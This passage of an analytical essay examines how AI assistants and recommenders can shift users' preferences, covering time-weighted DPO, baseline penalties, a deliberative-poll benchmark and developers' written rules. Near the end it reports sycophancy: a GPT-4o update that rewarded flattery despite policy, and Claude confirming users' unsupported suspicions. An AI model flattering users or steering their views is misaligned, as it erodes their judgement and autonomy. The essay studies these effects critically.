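Here aᵢ is the answer the rater chose, bᵢ is the one she rejected, tᵢ is the time step when she chose, and T is the present. As in ordinary DPO, r is the reward implied by how much training has raised the probability of an answer. The newest labels, from step T − 1, have a weight of 1, and each step further back multiplies the weight by γ, which is slightly below 1.

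Suppose 1,000 people compare a reply that takes the user's side with one that presents both sides, and 40% choose the one-sided reply. A year later, another 1,000 people compare the same two replies, and 60% choose it. Ordinary DPO treats the batches equally, so the one-sided reply gets half the votes and the fitted reward gap is zero. If each step is a month and γ is 0.9, the older batch counts for 0.9¹², or about 0.28, as much as the newer one. The weighted share for the one-sided reply is then

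(0.28 × 40% + 60%) / 1.28 ≈ 56%,

which gives a reward gap of about 0.22 in its favour. With γ at 0.8 the gap is 0.35, and the new batch alone would give 0.41.

This calculation doesn't depend on why the raters changed. They might have become more partisan because of events in the news or because an assistant had spent the year agreeing with them, but the same labels and dates would produce the same trained model. The same numbers could also come from a class of pupils choosing between algebra answers with and without the steps shown, in which case following the shift would be an improvement.

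A control group would let the team separate the two causes. Suppose some users, chosen at random, stopped using the assistant for the year, and the share of them choosing the one-sided reply rose only from 40% to 45%. The estimated induced shift would then be 15 of the 20 points. If the team trained towards 45% instead of 60%, the reward gap would go from 0.41 in favour of the one-sided reply to 0.20 against it. But this correction would also erase whatever the algebra class had learned from the assistant, because it removes the assistant's influence whether or not people welcomed it.

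Son and colleagues tested their method on simulated drift from outside causes, such as new information, cultural trends and changes in who answers the questions. In one test, answers to questions about global issues moved gradually from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion over 100 time steps. The method predicted the final preferences correctly in more than 60% of comparisons, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored the dates. In the tests that switched reward models partway through, its advantage reached 20 percentage points when the switch came late and affected most comparisons. The model in training did not cause the drift in any of these tests, so they provide little evidence about a feedback loop.

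A team also has to choose γ. The paper's theory sets it from an upper limit on the total drift in preferences, and assumes the team knows this limit. In practice, the team would have to estimate it or try several values of γ. With forgetting, the paper's guaranteed limit on the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels. Standard methods that assume fixed preferences need only four times as many.

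Even a model that follows the latest labels is somewhat out of date by the time people use it. Son and colleagues therefore place their method between two of the formal notions of alignment that Carroll, Foote and colleagues set out in 2024. The method prioritizes present preferences during training, but people who use the model later get one fitted to their past preferences.

### Penalising departures from a baseline

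Instead of following preferences wherever they go, a developer could try to stop the system from moving them too far. In their 2022 study of recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to do this before anybody uses the new system:

1. Train a predictive model on records of what past recommenders offered and what users chose, so that it estimates people's preferences and how they change.
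2. Use it to simulate how the same people would change under the proposed recommender.
3. Estimate how their preferences would have developed under a "safe shift", a kind of change that the designers trust.
4. Penalise the recommender if the content it leads people to choose would have appealed much less to them under the safe shift.

The researchers used two baselines, people's initial preferences and their natural preferences, meaning those they would have had without the system. They then trained a recommender to maximise the sum of three scores, which rate the content people chose by their preferences at the time, their initial preferences and their natural preferences.

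| Preferences used to score the chosen content | Trained for engagement only | Trained on all three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users began with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have had naturally | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The engagement-only recommender got people to like content that they would otherwise have disliked slightly. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%, a drop the paper calls slight. The researchers trained the second recommender to raise its scores in the bottom two rows, so its improvement there is unsurprising. Those scores show that the penalty works in the simulation, but not that the baselines are the right ones.

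For these figures, the researchers knew exactly how their simulated users worked. A company would have to rely on the predictive model, so the researchers tested that approach too. When they trained an engagement-only recommender on users simulated by the predictive model, the model estimated the total of the three scores at 7.17, more than double the true total of 3.36. For the penalised version, the estimate was 15.15, close to the true 15.52. The predictive model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it greatly overestimated the score of the one that a safety check most needs to catch.

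The natural baseline is hard to estimate because it concerns something that did not happen. Carroll and colleagues would have liked to know how a person's preferences would develop if she could take in all the available content and fully control how she changed. Since no such person exists, they substituted a recommender that picks content at random. But a random feed influences people too, and assistants have no obvious equivalent, since an assistant that replied at random would be useless.

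Preferences also can't be observed directly, so the method infers them from users' choices, using an assumed rule for how the choices relate to preferences. In the simulation, the inference still worked fairly well when this rule was somewhat wrong. The predictive model must also predict how users would react to an untried recommender, which requires data from many different recommenders. The simulated users' tastes varied along a single dimension. Carroll and colleagues expect real people to be harder to model because what people want also depends on their beliefs about the world.

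Even a good estimate of the natural shift would not settle whether a change was welcome. Without the assistant, the pupil might never have started to like worked answers, so the penalty would count his progress as a departure from the baseline. Carroll and colleagues accept that the method will penalise some harmless changes, because it treats every change as suspect unless the designers have listed it as safe. Designers can add to the list, and change that comes from hearing a fair discussion would be a good candidate if somebody could measure how such a discussion affects people's views.

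### Comparing an assistant with a deliberative poll

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. They then survey the same people again. The change in the average answer is a rough guide to how the public's views would change after reflection.

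*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used these changes as a standard for judging an AI's influence. Its 65 proposals came from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Half of the 12 topics concerned public policy, such as taxes and voting rules. The others concerned chatbots, including how human-like they should be and whether people should be free to have romantic relationships with them.

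The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and asked each to rate their views on one policy topic from 0 to 10. They randomly assigned about three-quarters to discuss the topic with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the rest to chat with a model about travel. Afterwards, everyone rated their views again. The models discussing policy were instructed only to conceal their name and maker, so the experiment also provides some of the missing evidence about assistants not told to persuade.

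For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in support after talking to an AI with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations, both on public policy (p = 0.02) and on chatbots (p = 0.01). The researchers found no such association among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

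Given these p-values, the association is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be weak, and individual proposals could have moved in opposite directions. The travel group was also about a third the size of the other, so its averages were noisier and an association was harder to detect. Directly testing the difference between the two groups' associations would give better evidence of whether the discussion mattered.

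After participants discussed a topic, their individual ratings had changed by an average of 0.94 points on public policy and 1.30 on chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction, so they include inconsistency that would occur without any AI. Hewitt and colleagues report that views moved significantly more than in the travel group, though the shifts were modest compared with those in experiments where researchers told the model to persuade.

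The six models had much the same influence on participants' opinions, but participants did not like them equally. They rated GPT-5 significantly lower than the others on most of the qualities they were asked about, and found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable. A company that compared only these ratings would have learned almost nothing about the models' influence.

### Where the comparison breaks down

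The AI conversations did not reproduce one important effect of the polls, bringing people's opinions closer together. The standard deviation of opinions fell by about 0.13 in the polls but rose by 0.11 on public policy and 0.10 on chatbots after people talked to an AI. The difference between this rise and the change in the travel group was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the AI conversations (+0.03), although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

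An average can hide this sort of difference. Suppose equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans rate a proposal, with Democrats starting at 7 and Republicans at 3. A poll that leaves Democrats at 7 and moves Republicans to 3.6 raises the overall average from 5 to 5.3. An assistant that moves Democrats to 7.8 and Republicans to 2.8 raises the average by the same amount, but it widens the gap between the groups from 4 points to 5, while the poll narrows it to 3.4.

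Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain why AI conversations did not bring people together, but they did not test this. The difference may also be that people in a deliberative poll meet opponents who sincerely believe what they argue. A balanced assistant can summarise the other side's arguments, but the user doesn't meet anyone who believes them.

Deliberative polls also may not be the right standard. Experts choose what goes into the briefing materials, and others might have chosen differently. The approach comes from a liberal democratic tradition, and all the data are American. Polls also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration for this reason, and opinions about chatbots from 2023 may already be outdated. An assistant with newer or fuller information might move people away from the poll's result for good reasons.

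In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt add that another random sample might not have changed its mind in the same way after deliberating. They also warn that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. They therefore don't want developers to train models to match the polls. Training on the polls would also defeat the purpose, because a model could learn to push users towards known results. They would instead treat a zero or, especially, a negative correlation with the polls as a warning sign.

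A national average on tax reform is also little help in predicting what the woman would think of her assistant on reflection. But a company could use the same procedure with its own users. It could ask a random sample of them to rate pairs of replies, show them how the assistant tends to behave, have them discuss the pairs with people who disagree, and then ask them to rate the pairs again. A control group would rate the pairs twice without the discussion. If deliberation turned many people against one-sided replies, the company would have a good reason not to train on ordinary ratings of those replies.

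### What a company could do now

Asking users for ratings later is an easy way to approximate their considered preferences. In the 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 60% of an AI's effect on political attitudes had disappeared after a month, so a delay can let some persuasion wear off. But it doesn't remove lasting changes, so delayed ratings are most useful for practical advice whose results people can see.

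A company can also ask new users what they want before they start. They might rate some sample replies, or say whether they would like the assistant to challenge them. These answers predate their use of the company's product, but most will have used another assistant, and many will have no settled view. Written statements may also be hard to use, since participants in the PRISM-X study liked a model less when its instructions included written information about them. I would have the company treat early answers as a reference point rather than a permanent instruction, and investigate if people's ratings move far from them.

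Settings let people choose how the assistant treats them, outside the conversations in which it might influence that choice. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), ChatGPT users can choose a base style and tone and adjust characteristics such as warmth. A setting for frankness would suit Diana, who could ask her AI trainer in the morning to nag her in the evening. Settings would also let the pupil change his mind about worked answers without affecting anyone else. But many people never change a default, so the developer still has to choose one. Months of flattery could also lead the woman to turn frankness off. The company could then show her a frank reply and a flattering one to somebody else's quarrel, where she has less at stake, and ask her to confirm her choice.

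To find out how a new model affects its users' preferences, a company could keep a randomly chosen group on the old model and compare how the two groups rate a fixed set of replies over the following months. This isolates the effect of the update but not the effect of using an assistant at all, since both groups use one.

The old model would have to stay the same, but companies usually change their products. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and GPT-5.1 in March, and moved existing GPT-5.1 conversations to newer models. A model can also change while keeping its name. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational default personality in January 2026 and a more measured style in February. A company would need to freeze the instructions and memory features as well as the model, while still giving everyone urgent safety fixes.

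Updates that reach only some users offer a weaker substitute. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes the company's announcements, records that on 29 October 2026 OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering for people on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans but left the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged. OpenAI could check whether the two groups' preferences in replies diverged after the update, but Plus and Pro subscribers differ from Free and Go users, so their preferences might have diverged anyway.

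These measures need not apply to every feature of a reply. Current ratings are probably good enough for features such as clear formatting, where a change in taste does little harm. Agreement with the user and emotional warmth need more care, because experiments have linked them to changes in people's judgement or attachment. If a company finds that its assistant has changed how users rate either one, it makes sense to stop training on that part of the ratings until the company can compare them with judgements users made later or after reflection. In the meantime, the company has to use a written standard to decide how the assistant should behave.

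### What developers' written rules promise

OpenAI publishes such a standard, the *Model Spec*. The October 2025 edition says that OpenAI will not allow anyone to use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, and that it aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. That edition added a section, "Respect real-world ties", which OpenAI describes as discouraging language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The section has the highest level of authority, so neither users nor outside developers can override it.

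Other rules concern opinions more directly. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier edition, says that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises not to use its hidden instructions in products such as ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. It also says that it does not want to decide what is moral for everybody by training models to obey only the instructions it considers good for society.

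Releasebot reports that OpenAI reorganised the document on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision also added guidance on memory and personalisation, both of which could give an assistant more influence over a particular user.

Rules against agendas and intentional bias cover only part of the problem. An assistant that agrees with everyone can leave people surer of what they already thought, even though it has no agenda in the ordinary sense and even if nobody at the company intended it. A rule against encouraging emotional reliance comes closer to addressing the problem because it concerns the effect on the user. None of these rules specifies whether to train on a user's earlier, current or considered preferences when they conflict.

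A model may also behave differently from what its developer's written rules require. The October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* acknowledges that OpenAI's production models do not yet fully reflect it. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on how well models follow their developers' specifications, cites the sycophantic GPT-4o update as an example of a model breaking the written rules. OpenAI's training rewarded flattery despite the company's policy against it, and the training affected the model more than the policy did.

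Anthropic also trains Claude using a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution, but its researchers found conversations in which Claude enthusiastically confirmed users' unsupported suspicions about their relatives. To find out whether a rule about influence works, a company has to test each new model on people, with a control group, and measure both what they think afterwards and how much they liked the conversation.
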